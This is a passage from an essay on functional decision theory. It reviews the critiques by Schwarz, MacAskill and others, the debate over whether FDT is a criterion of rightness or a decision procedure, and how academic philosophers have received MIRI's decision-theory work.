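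FDT grew out of two earlier theories from the community. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treated a choice as the output of a computation, but it took what the agent had observed as fixed. According to *New paper*, MIRI's 2017 announcement of related work, this was a mistake. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong. A UDT agent compares policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation, using the probabilities it had before observing anything. MIRI intended FDT as a general term for theories of this kind, and one that was easier to explain to philosophers.

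Some philosophers had been working on similar ideas for decades. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* that when being disposed to keep agreements benefits you, it is also rational to keep them. Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", carrying out a good plan even when you would gain by abandoning it. Christopher Meacham examined a "cohesive" theory on which you should do whatever you would have bound yourself to do in advance. On Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" theory, you choose an act according to how well people disposed to perform it fare. Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should themselves take one box. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Wolfgang Schwarz placed FDT in the same family as Fisher's and Meacham's theories. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly added the mathematical function, which connects a choice to twins and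 predictors anywhere in space and time.

### Schwarz's referee report

Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal. In 2018 he took the unusual step of publishing his report on his blog, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he also explained why he thought the theory was wrong. The paper had already been revised once. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper.

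He called many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts "gems" and denied that the editors had rejected the paper because outsiders wrote it. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, misrepresented its relation to the existing literature, and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments. He did not object to it for failing to convince him, since published papers rarely do. The paper discussed neither Fisher's theory nor *Morals by Agreement*, although the public version cites a later article by Gauthier. It also treated CDT and EDT as known failures, when their defenders have detailed answers to most of the cases it used against them.

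Schwarz's simplest objection to the theory is a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz finds this "insane" because you are already being blackmailed, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

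Whether an FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts its choice. Suppose she demands $1, threatens a ruin that would cost the agent $1,000,000, and threatens only those she expects to pay. A policy of paying costs $1. A policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that she wrongly expects the agent to pay. The agent therefore refuses only if that chance is below one in a million. This makes it less stubborn than it first appears, but it will still accept ruin to save $1 if the blackmailer is accurate enough.

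A reader called artifax replied under the post that an FDT agent could never face this choice if the blackmailer were perfect, and that with an imperfect one she would face it so rarely that she would still do better on average. Schwarz, who had stipulated an imperfect blackmailer, agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but denied that this determines what someone should do once the threat has arrived. Another defender, dxu, argued that you can't be sure you are the real person, because you might be a hypothetical version in the blackmailer's calculations whose refusal would prevent the real threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

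Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by claiming that its agents get more utility, and Schwarz objects that this depends on how you measure it. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better, but over a whole life someone who refuses may do better because she receives fewer threats. This depends on the world she lives in, since someone could also decide to punish people for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such punishments as unfair. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, and they admit they cannot yet define this precisely.

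Schwarz later tested this idea with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon works out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if you would have taken both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes here, but people who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, while the others leave with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair because the demon rewards behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz replies that in both cases the reward goes to people with a certain disposition. The cases do differ, because in Newcomb's problem you can earn the million by what you predictably do in that same problem, but this doesn't explain why only such problems should count when comparing theories.

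A commenter gave a better defence of FDT, arguing that problems like Newcomb's are common because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another. He had already argued that a CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer and so, like an FDT agent, would seldom be threatened. FDT's defenders object that giving the agent pride changes the problem. That is true of the blackmail puzzle, but the commenter was arguing about which kind of person does well in life, and Schwarz's reply is a good answer to that argument.

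His Procreation case is harder for FDT. You are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, though you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably never have been born. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent with the same father has none and is happy.

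Defenders reply that the comparison is lopsided because the CDT agent has an FDT father. If each father followed the same theory as his child, the CDT agent's father would have had no children, and the CDT agent wouldn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about a game in which someone punishes whoever acts like a copy of the FDT agent. They think the CDT agent should then have to play against a copy of herself, but they don't know how to make such adjustments in a principled way. The reply also changes Schwarz's case. In his version, your father made his choice without regard to yours, so being disposed to have children doesn't help you the way being disposed to refuse blackmail would, and someone who wanted you to have a good life would not make you an FDT agent.

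### Supposing that mathematics were different

Schwarz's most serious technical complaint is that FDT asks what would happen if F(x), the output of your decision function, were different, although a mathematical function has only one output for each input. If yours is "one box", asking what would happen if it were "both" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

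The drawback affects every calculation an FDT agent makes. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. Schwarz points out that if FDT's output in Newcomb's problem were different, it would follow that box B was empty, that it held a million, and that it held a round square. Using probabilities doesn't obviously help, because the agent would have to be certain both of elementary arithmetic and of something that elementary arithmetic rules out, which the laws of probability forbid. The agent would also need to know whether FDT's outputs in other problems would change.

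Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem is, by Yudkowsky and Soares's account, almost certain that she will take one box. MIRI's logical induction gives sensible probabilities to unproved statements, but MIRI acknowledged in 2017 that it was not clear how to use these to calculate expected utilities in inconsistent scenarios.

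FDT's defenders also argue that CDT has the same problem. If physics determines what you will do, a causal theorist who imagines you doing something else is also imagining something impossible. Schwarz denies this. When he considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines an ordinary possible situation in which you also decide to take one box. He suggests that an FDT agent could do something similar by supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses one box", which is possible because such agents can exist. He does not see why Yudkowsky and Soares chose an impossible supposition instead. His change would avoid the problem but make FDT more like Fisher's theory.

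### MacAskill's critique

The following year, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, examined the theory after a colleague suggested that he try to find out why many rationalists took FDT seriously and academic decision theorists did not. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) called the problems with the theory in its current form fatal, though he said he meant the post as a sign of respect. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied in the comments to nearly every point.

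MacAskill's best-known case is Bomb. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She erred only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right and that the bomb is in Left.

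Now that you have seen the bomb, Left means certain death and Right means losing $100. But suppose you had to choose a rule beforehand, and let D be the loss from your death in dollars. With the rule "take Right", you lose $100. With the rule "take Left", you lose nothing unless the predictor errs, so your expected loss is D ÷ 10²⁴. Right is the better rule only if

D > $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶

That is about a trillion times the world's annual output. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death unless she values her life at more than that. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle that FDT violates, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you the most.

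Demski replied that the person who burns is like a gambler who made a good bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favor, and lost. He added that a decision problem isn't complete until we know how people come to face it, and that hardly anyone who follows the rule "take Left" would ever see the bomb. This is a coherent way to judge a rule, but the person looking at the bomb can still take Right, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet.

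Another commenter pointed out that it matters what the simulated version of you saw. If it saw no bomb, the prediction had nothing to do with how you act on seeing one, and a follower of UDT can safely take Right. If it saw a bomb, you might be the simulation. Someone who cares about all her copies should then take Left, but someone who cares only about herself would reason that her choice matters only if she is real, and take Right. The commenter conceded that UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness and that humans may well have it, so a version of MacAskill's argument works for them.

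Both sides agree that if you could bind yourself before the prediction, you should bind yourself to Left, just as you should bind yourself to take one box in Newcomb's problem. They disagree about what you should do if you never bound yourself. FDT's defenders think you should still take Left, because an ideal agent acts as she would have committed herself to act. Schwarz and MacAskill think you should take the option that is now better, since nothing stops you. I can't find a neutral case that would settle this, and neither side has offered one.

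### Which predictions count

MacAskill also argued that FDT often fails to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, the answer that motivated it. A predictor might base her prediction only on where you come from, because she knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She would not be running anything like your algorithm, so an FDT agent would treat the connection as a mere correlation and take both boxes. But the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

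Demski was willing to accept that you should take both boxes when the predictor uses such crude methods. MacAskill's example is also weaker than it looks, because a Scot who knows that she is Scottish, and that the predictor looked at nothing else, learns nothing about the prediction from her own choice, so EDT also favours taking both. The point is stronger if the predictor relies on a gene that you can't check. People who take one box would then be richer on average, yet FDT agents would take both. FDT's defenders would have to say that the one-boxers are richer because of the gene rather than their choice, which is very close to what causal theorists say about Newcomb's problem.

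A related worry is that FDT's advice could change abruptly. A series of cases could begin with a gene and end with a full simulation of the person choosing, with each case slightly more like a mind than the last. At some point the advice must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Demski answered that every theory has such switching points, since a tiny change in value can make one option better than another.

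Demski's answer works if dependence can be uncertain. Let c be the probability you give to the prediction depending on your algorithm. Taking one box is then better by

c × $979,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000

The two options are equally good when c is about 0.1%, so the change in advice at that point does not make you worse off. But you can assign a probability to the prediction depending on your algorithm only if there is a fact about whether it does.

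MacAskill doubts that there is a fact of the matter about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it displays a minus sign whenever ours would not and omits it whenever ours would display one. The two calculators run different algorithms if the minus sign means the same thing there as here, but the same algorithm if it means "positive" there. We can't tell which is true from the physical machines alone, and whether a predictor has run your algorithm may likewise depend on how we interpret it. Counting any two processes that match under some interpretation as the same algorithm would make the problem worse. If a process in the US economy happened to match yours in this way, you would have to imagine the economy changing whenever you considered a different choice.

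Demski agreed that this was a big challenge and that a good account must not have such consequences. He thinks we need facts about which computations are happening for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. That gives people who share his view of the mind a reason to hope for a solution, but it doesn't supply one. He said the difficulty with the impossible suppositions was "so grave as to seem (to me, at present) to be damning" if some other theory could avoid it, but he doubted that any could.

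Demski took "most utility" to mean the highest expected utility by the probabilities that define the problem at the start, which is how UDT ranks policies. MacAskill objected that this would have you eat an avocado sandwich rather than a hummus one because you once expected to prefer it, even after tasting both and finding that you prefer hummus. Demski is clearly right that a policy can take account of what you learn, and that "eat whichever you turn out to prefer" beats "eat avocado" by your original probabilities. His standard still won't persuade a causal theorist, who has no reason to judge an act by probabilities that are now out of date. MacAskill suspected that the theories weren't true rivals, since FDT seemed to be about which decision procedure to have rather than which acts are right.

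### FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*

A second paper on FDT, which Soares wrote with the academic decision theorist Benjamin Levinstein, did get into a leading journal. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) argued for the theory with cases meant to be less divisive than Newcomb's problem. In one case, Death, a perfect predictor, tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already chosen where to go by predicting where you will be. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and you will survive only if he is in the other city. A CDT agent who expects to stay has a reason to leave, and once she expects to leave, she has a reason to stay.

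Levinstein and Soares then add Mount Olympus. Climbing it costs $1,001, but if you die there you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. Survival is worth $1,000. These are the payoffs in dollars:

| You go to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

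A CDT agent never climbs Olympus, because it is the worst choice wherever Death is. An FDT agent does climb it, because Death is always where the agent is, so the only possible payoffs are 0 in Aleppo, 0 in Damascus and 500 on Olympus.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* also uses a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which someone offers you a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so choosing your city by coin flip gives you a 50% chance of survival instead of none. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she values the coin at $499 and at least one city at $500 or more, and turns the coin down.

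Levinstein and Soares believe their cases "should be uncontroversially fatal", but that is too strong. Schwarz had already written that most causal theorists don't think CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong. The Olympus case also has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, because climbing is worse wherever Death is and yet predictably leaves you better off. Anyone who takes both boxes can consistently refuse to climb. The case makes the consequences of refusing more vivid, which may persuade people who were undecided, but it adds no new premise. It also doesn't favour FDT over EDT, because followers of EDT climb too. The paper relies on XOR Blackmail to distinguish the two.

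The paper is more careful than the one Schwarz refereed. It credits Gauthier, Meacham and Spohn with related ideas. It acknowledges that an FDT agent takes both boxes if the predictor looks only at eye colour, and that there is still no full theory of impossible suppositions or of when two algorithms are similar enough for one to count as a version of the other. The journal's decision to publish it suggests that Schwarz was right about why the earlier paper failed. Philosophers were willing to publish an unfinished theory by someone outside the universities when the paper presented it clearly and was open about its gaps.

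Levinstein has since treated FDT as one of several positions worth comparing. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein argue that EDT is flawed but that Newcomb's problem doesn't reveal the flaw, since FDT and cohesive decision theory recommend the same choice as EDT there.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Few academics have accepted FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an EA Forum post of June 2026, puts the number of academic decision theorists who accept it at "literally zero". Its author, who is sympathetic to the rationalists, first counted Levinstein as a supporter, then corrected this. The figure is one person's impression rather than a survey result, but it fits the published record.

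*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* mostly develops the objections of Schwarz and MacAskill and adds a new case. One predictor checks whether you have a gene that is 99.9% correlated with taking both boxes. Another simulates you with 99.9% accuracy, and the two always make the same prediction. An FDT agent takes both boxes if the first predictor filled them and one box if the second did. The post calls this very implausible, since it can't matter which of two identical predictions someone used to fill the boxes.

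FDT's defenders could answer that two things can be perfectly correlated without one depending on the other. A barometer may fall before every storm, but forcing the needle down doesn't bring a storm. Likewise, they could say, the gene would have been the same if you had chosen differently, but the simulation's prediction would have been different. Causal theorists rely on this kind of distinction themselves, so they can't object to it in general. But they can explain it with ordinary causes, whereas FDT's defenders need the missing account of what would follow if a function had a different output.

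LessWrong's readers voted the post down to −13, while on the EA Forum it reached 7. The title of an August 2025 post that links to MacAskill's critique attributes many such critiques to "Confusion About Newcomblike Problems". Another defender was more conciliatory in July 2026 and proposed describing FDT as a theory of commitment. On this version, you should act as you would have committed yourself to act, even when the act is irrational by itself, so the person who takes Left in Bomb is keeping a commitment that was worth making. This defender agrees with Schwarz and MacAskill that the act is irrational and defends only the policy.

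The worries about abrupt changes and about sandwiches have good answers. The answers to Bomb and blackmail are coherent, but a critic can reasonably reject them. Procreation remains a counterexample to the claim that FDT agents always do at least as well as other agents in fair problems, unless someone can give a principled reason why it is unfair. Nobody has yet explained how to suppose that a function has a different output, or when two physical processes run the same algorithm. In a story about an exact copy of you, the storyteller can stipulate the answers. But an FDT agent facing a human predictor who is merely a good judge of character would have to work them out, and so far she has no method for that.

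## Why philosophers enjoy this work and doubt that it matters

Hardly any academic philosophers accept FDT, but several enjoy the community's work. Kenny Easwaran, who works on probability and decision theory, is one of the friendliest. In *Interview with Kenny Easwaran*, D'Alessandro (2021) suggested to him that rationalists and academics have much the same interests but rarely talk. Easwaran thought they were talking more, and mentioned the paper Soares wrote with Levinstein. He called "Logical Induction" one of the best advances in decades on how a Bayesian can be uncertain about mathematics, though he didn't know whether any journal had published it.

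Easwaran never calls the work unimportant in the interview, but his view undercuts much of what MIRI claims for its theory. He thinks CDT and MIRI's theory answer different questions. CDT evaluates a choice you make at the last possible moment, when the boxes are already full or empty, so under CDT you should take both. MIRI's theory evaluates a choice you make as early as possible, about what kind of agent to be, and under MIRI's theory you should be the kind that takes one. Humans can make both kinds of choice, though not reliably, and he thinks neither theory is "right". If so, MIRI's researchers have described a real and interesting kind of choice but have not found a replacement for CDT.

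Other philosophers also mix liking and doubt, to varying degrees. Schwarz enjoyed Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* and his blog posts, but had "always struggled" with his writing on decision theory, which Yudkowsky seems to regard as his main field. MacAskill offered *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* as a sign of respect, but in it he called FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves said in a podcast interview that she could not tell whether the community had a genuine rival to the standard theories or "just some intriguing ideas" that might lead to one. The blogger behind *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* thinks that many analytic philosophers are sympathetic to the rationalists, and that virtually all of these sympathizers have the same complaint about philosophical errors.

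Most of these philosophers doubt that the theory is correct or complete, which is different from doubting that its subject matters. Schwarz, for example, rejects FDT but grants that Yudkowsky and Soares made a significant point in their paper.

### The reasons for doubt

Greaves complained that nobody had written up these theories as precisely as the standard ones. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), largely agrees with her. He has written that neither he nor anyone else has found a rigorous version without serious open problems. He sees UDT as a promising direction for research rather than a good decision theory.

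Schwarz points out that FDT lacks a representation theorem. Causal theorists can support CDT with one, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain simple conditions will choose as if maximizing expected utility as CDT defines it. A critic must then say which condition is unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed they could easily adapt one of these theorems, by the philosopher James Joyce, to FDT. But Joyce's proof assumes that your probabilities remain consistent when you suppose that you act in a certain way, and Schwarz doubts that they do when you have to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Without such a theorem, the case for FDT depends heavily on people's reactions to thought experiments about boxes and blackmailers. This is a good reason not to accept FDT yet, but new theories often start out imprecise, so it doesn't justify ignoring FDT.

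The complaint that rationalists miss existing literature is also partly right. Dai once wrote on LessWrong that it was curious that his ideas had no following in universities, and asked how big academia's blind spots were. Readers who knew the field answered that McClennen's resolute choice, which resembles part of UDT, has its own section in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s introductory article on choices over time. One of them said that academics might ask the same question about LessWrong. Dai replied that philosophers had published the parts of UDT, but that UDT was the first theory to combine choosing a policy in advance with treating the choice as the output of a computation. He added that the journal's referees had not made Levinstein and Soares use the name of an older theory. Dai's defence of the combination is reasonable, but LessWrong's readers would have judged more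 accurately how much was new if they had known the older work.

Another objection is that the cases on which the theories disagree hardly ever happen. Schwarz says this of Newcomb's problem. He accepts that people often face situations with a similar structure, and that evolution may have prepared us for them, but he thinks they can manage without a new decision theory if they care about one another. In one of his cases, the police arrest a woman and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses, because that shortens her own sentence whatever her clone does. Now suppose she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, so that she adds the two together:

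| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| She confesses | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

Silence is now never worse and sometimes much better, so CDT permits it, and recommends it if there is any chance the clone stays silent.

This is a strong objection to FDT as advice for people, who have no exact copies and seldom meet a predictor who can read their minds. The objection is weaker for software, because a program can have thousands of running copies, and anyone who has its code can predict it by running it. Easwaran describes MIRI's subject as the decision theory that an AI would choose for itself if it could inspect and change its own code. But even if machines often face such problems, solving them would not necessarily make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's advisers had already raised this objection to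 MIRI's other research. Whether decision theory helps depends partly on what a decision theory is for, which philosophers and MIRI's researchers disagree about.

### A standard for choices or a way of making them

In 2019 Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, took questions from effective altruists online. One of them was troubled that academic experts were so sceptical of MIRI's decision theories, and wanted either to hear of some academics who were excited by the work or to get a good explanation of why the experts were wrong. Shlegeris said that he understood the criticisms by Schwarz and MacAskill and did not find them persuasive, though he guessed that Schwarz was right about the missing literature. He thought academics were just less interested in his question of how to write down a decision theory that would have good results if he built an agent that used it.

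Ben Garfinkel, a researcher sympathetic to CDT, joined the discussion and explained the disagreement with a distinction that MacAskill had also used. The distinction is between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a choice correct, and a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. In MacAskill's example, the standard for success in chess is checkmating your opponent, but a player who thought about nothing else would play badly. Good players also follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, utilitarians judge acts by how much wellbeing they produce, but someone who tried to calculate this before every act might do less good than someone who was kind to her friends and almost never lied.

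According to Garfinkel, philosophers who defend CDT are usually defending a criterion, while people in AI safety usually mean a procedure. You can accept the criterion without wanting anyone to use the procedure. Suppose you are designing a machine that will face Newcomb's problem next year, and the predictor will study your design before she fills the boxes. In the ordinary problem, a causal theorist ignores the link between choice and prediction because the boxes are already full or empty. Here your design will help cause the prediction, so a causal theorist takes the link into account. With the same prizes and accuracy as before, the expected payoff under CDT is $990,000 for a machine that takes one box and $11,000 for one that takes both.

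So a causal theorist should build a machine that takes one box, even though she thinks taking one box is the wrong choice once the machine is facing the boxes. Garfinkel said he would not build AI systems that always did what CDT recommended, and he did not think any of the CDT supporters he knew would either. He concluded that the academic debate was probably not very relevant to AI safety. If so, MIRI could be excused for neglecting the literature, but it would also have presented FDT to philosophers as an answer to a question FDT didn't address.

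Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, rejected this compromise. He argued that it makes no difference whether a decision happens in a brain or in an AI, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. He said that MIRI's researchers were mainly interested in the criterion. They called the theory "functional" instead of "algorithmic" because it concerns which outputs an agent gives, not how it arrives at them. They thought the strange advice of CDT and EDT revealed a gap in people's understanding of decisions, and that closing it would help explain how intelligent systems work. They were not looking for a theory to install in an AI.

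Bensinger also objected that CDT would require its followers to turn themselves into agents that don't follow it. Garfinkel agreed but thought the objection was weak, since many philosophers say the same of utilitarianism without concluding that it is false. He was more troubled that UDT sometimes requires you to do what you know will make things worse, as in MacAskill's Bomb. Bensinger replied that a general policy of never making things worse would itself make things worse. No criterion can avoid both faults, and Garfinkel admitted that he had little more than intuition for deciding which was more serious.

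Another participant wondered whether anything was left to argue about, since there might be no perfect criterion for decisions, just as Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can meet a short list of attractive requirements. Garfinkel thought this was possible, and said AI researchers would then have even less reason to read the academic literature, because its main question would have no answer.

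Garfinkel was right to distinguish a standard from a method. Bensinger's comparison with calculators doesn't refute him, because everyone in the discussion could agree that the same standard applies to brains and machines and still accept the distinction. But Bensinger had a better argument, which shows that the choice of standard can affect what you build. CDT recommends a design that accounts for its influence on later predictions but ignores predictions already made. Suppose the predictor filled the boxes yesterday, after simulating you, the designer, to find out what kind of machine you would build. CDT then recommends building a machine that takes both boxes, because your design can't change what is in them, while FDT recommends building one that takes only one. Garfinkel had expected the theories to agree about AI design, but by the end he was less sure. Still, neither he nor Bensinger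 described a case of this kind that would affect whether a real AI system was safe.

### Judging a theory by its success

Bensinger suggested that MIRI's work followed an approach philosophers already knew. In 2018 the philosopher Preston Greene had described a family of "success-first" decision theories, which judge a decision rule by how well the people who use it do. Greene compares the decision theorist to an engineer who invents decision rules and to a scientist who tests them, as a pharmaceutical researcher tests drugs. He includes Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham among those who have worked in this way. Bensinger conceded that the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares explained its relation to such work poorly, because they knew the philosophical literature less well.

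This makes FDT easier for academics to place, but it doesn't show that FDT is the most successful theory, because that depends on how you measure success. A vaccine that prevents nearly all infections but makes the remaining few more deadly may look excellent if you count everyone who was vaccinated and terrible if you count only those who became infected. FDT's defenders count everyone, including the people nobody tries to blackmail because they would refuse to pay. Schwarz prefers to compare how people do across many decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about, and he thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that measure.

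A health ministry choosing a vaccine should consider everyone, and so should an engineer choosing how a machine will make decisions. But this advice doesn't help a patient who is already infected. The comparison therefore supports FDT more as a guide to design than as an account of what someone should do after the threat has arrived. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* noted in 2026 that many people have suspected that LessWrong's decision theorists are attempting something different from the academics, yet the debate is still at an impasse.

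### The case against the academics

The community's defenders can say that universities are badly organized for recognizing work like this. Journals are slow to publish. Easwaran's paper on the different kinds of choice had been on the website of the journal *Synthese* since mid-2019, but according to D'Alessandro, the journal still listed it as "forthcoming" in 2021. Schwarz says highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so outsiders can learn little about a paper from a rejection alone.

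Stuart Armstrong, who had worked with MIRI on the off switch, submitted a paper on anthropic reasoning to seven journals. All of them rejected it, some after asking for revisions. Anthropic reasoning is about what you can conclude from the fact that you exist to make an observation. Philosophers mostly discuss which probabilities to assign in such cases, but Armstrong asked which decisions to make. He said that referees either did not think the paper important enough or were committed to the approach based on probability. He thought academics tended to stay within their specialties, and his paper fit none of them. Dai had a similar experience with a paper he submitted to a leading cryptography conference. The comments were very short, and he thought none of the reviewers had understood the main idea. He decided to avoid academic publishing and post his ideas where interested people would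 answer at once.

In *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, Muehlhauser complained of narrow fashions in philosophy. He thought it was easier to publish on Gettier problems (cases of justified true belief that don't seem to be knowledge) than on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself. This was probably true in 2011. Few people outside MIRI were working on the question about machines then, so if it turns out to matter, the institute deserves credit for starting early.

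But these stories come from the rejected authors, and some of the details support the referees' decisions. Armstrong acknowledged that he might have explained his idea badly and that he had not cited work that could have supported his starting point. Another commenter found that learning what academic readers wanted made papers stronger. When Dai complained that academics were neglecting the most promising direction in decision theory, a reader who knew the literature replied that the field had many other interesting questions and that Dai might be wrong about which ones were open.

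Logical induction supports the community's case better than FDT does. MIRI's researchers made progress on an old philosophical problem while working outside universities. Their work impressed Easwaran, a specialist in the subject, without first passing peer review at a journal.

Academics have also paid some attention to MIRI's questions. Easwaran's paper came out of a conference in Cambridge where decision theorists met researchers from MIRI and from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Liu, Hartmann and Price also took up the subject in an academic journal, in *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*.

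### When to disagree with experts

Even if academic philosophy has all these faults, it doesn't follow that rationalists have done better. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, argued this in 2017, in a debate about Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*. Lewis said that outsiders can be confident against the experts only if many fields are so badly organized that a thoughtful outsider could do better, and if the outsider can tell which fields those are. Otherwise, he said, outsiders can still explore their own ideas, which might lead to something important, but they should trust the experts' view more than their own.

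Lewis thought the rationalists had a poor record, with one big success, on AI, and little else. Yudkowsky's book relied partly on his having been right about Japan's monetary policy, but Lewis pointed out that Yudkowsky had taken that argument from a recognized authority. Although Lewis was an atheist, he found LessWrong's treatment of religion rudimentary compared with the academic debate. He suspected that the community's philosophy was most persuasive to people who did not know the subject.

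Decision theory was one of Lewis's main examples. Some academic decision theorists had attended MIRI's workshops, and Chalmers had shown the work to others. As far as Lewis could tell, their opinions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. He thought it more likely that the rationalists had pursued an unproductive approach without experts to correct them than that the specialists had failed to recognize a breakthrough.

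A defender of Yudkowsky replied that new ideas can take decades to spread between fields, and that philosophers might have missed easy discoveries because few of them knew enough about information theory and computing. Lewis answered that Quine and the logical positivists had tried similar approaches long before, and that philosophers had found problems with those approaches.

Lewis's argument is a good reason not to be confident in FDT as a criterion of rightness. His evidence was thin, since he had heard directly or indirectly from only a few decision theorists and had not studied the arguments himself, but the criticisms that Schwarz and MacAskill later published fit what he reported. The argument has less force against MIRI's interest in what to build, because an expert on which acts are rational is not necessarily an expert on how a machine should reason. But a rationalist who relies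 on this difference can't also claim that FDT proves the academics' theories wrong.

Dai has since made some of the same criticisms from inside the community. He thinks people who work on AI safety inherited several harmful attitudes from Yudkowsky. One was that decision theory was the most important philosophical problem they had to solve. Another was that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs but philosophical problems are not very hard, so AI researchers can solve them along the way. Dai admits that he benefited from the first attitude, because it made his own interests seem centrally important.

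He agrees that academic philosophy has faults, but he thinks philosophical problems are hard for everyone. He sees the shortage of good philosophers as a sign that humanity is not ready for advanced AI, and he thinks nobody should treat it as permission to rely on their own philosophical opinions. He compares AI companies without professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only professional philosopher he knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell, at Anthropic.

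Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, disagreed with him. She thinks philosophers made slow progress because they lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now provides. She also warned that people who demand perfect foundations for every new idea will never make progress. Another commenter objected that turning a philosophical question into mathematics usually removes whatever made people care about it. Logical induction supports Kosoy's view, because its theorems answer a question philosophers were already asking. FDT does not yet support it, because its critics doubt the parts that nobody has managed to put into mathematics.

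Dai's criticism carries particular weight because he helped invent this kind of theory. He recalls that people on LessWrong were excited at first because UDT and FDT seemed to solve many problems at once. They then kept finding new problems with no clear solution, and he is no longer sure that UDT is even on the right track. He has also wondered whether academics foresaw these difficulties and so never became excited.

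### What would show that the work matters

As a referee, Easwaran asks whether a paper has an idea that people will want to discuss, including people who disagree with its conclusion. He thinks this matters more than whether the paper is right. FDT passes that test, since Schwarz and MacAskill both explained at length why they reject it. A harder test would be whether philosophers who reject FDT use its ideas to solve problems of their own.

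FDT would also have to become precise enough to use. One test would be to take a new case, in which the predictor is only a fairly good judge of character, and ask two people who know the theory, separately, what FDT recommends. At present they could easily give different answers without either having made a mistake. If they reliably agreed and could show their reasoning, Greaves's doubt would no longer apply.

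Neither result would show that the work makes AI safer. To show that, someone would have to describe a realistic AI system that followers of CDT and FDT would design differently, and show that one of the designs is more dangerous. Bensinger has a more modest hope, that the research will help people understand how intelligent systems reason. To support it, an engineer would have to use that understanding to find or prevent a fault that ordinary testing had missed. Neither MIRI nor its academic critics have yet produced an example of either kind.

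## MIRI's turn from research to campaigning for a halt, 2018 to 2026

In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, keeping new results inside the institute unless its staff saw a particular safety benefit in releasing them. Outsiders, who already doubted that MIRI's work mattered, would now see even less of it.

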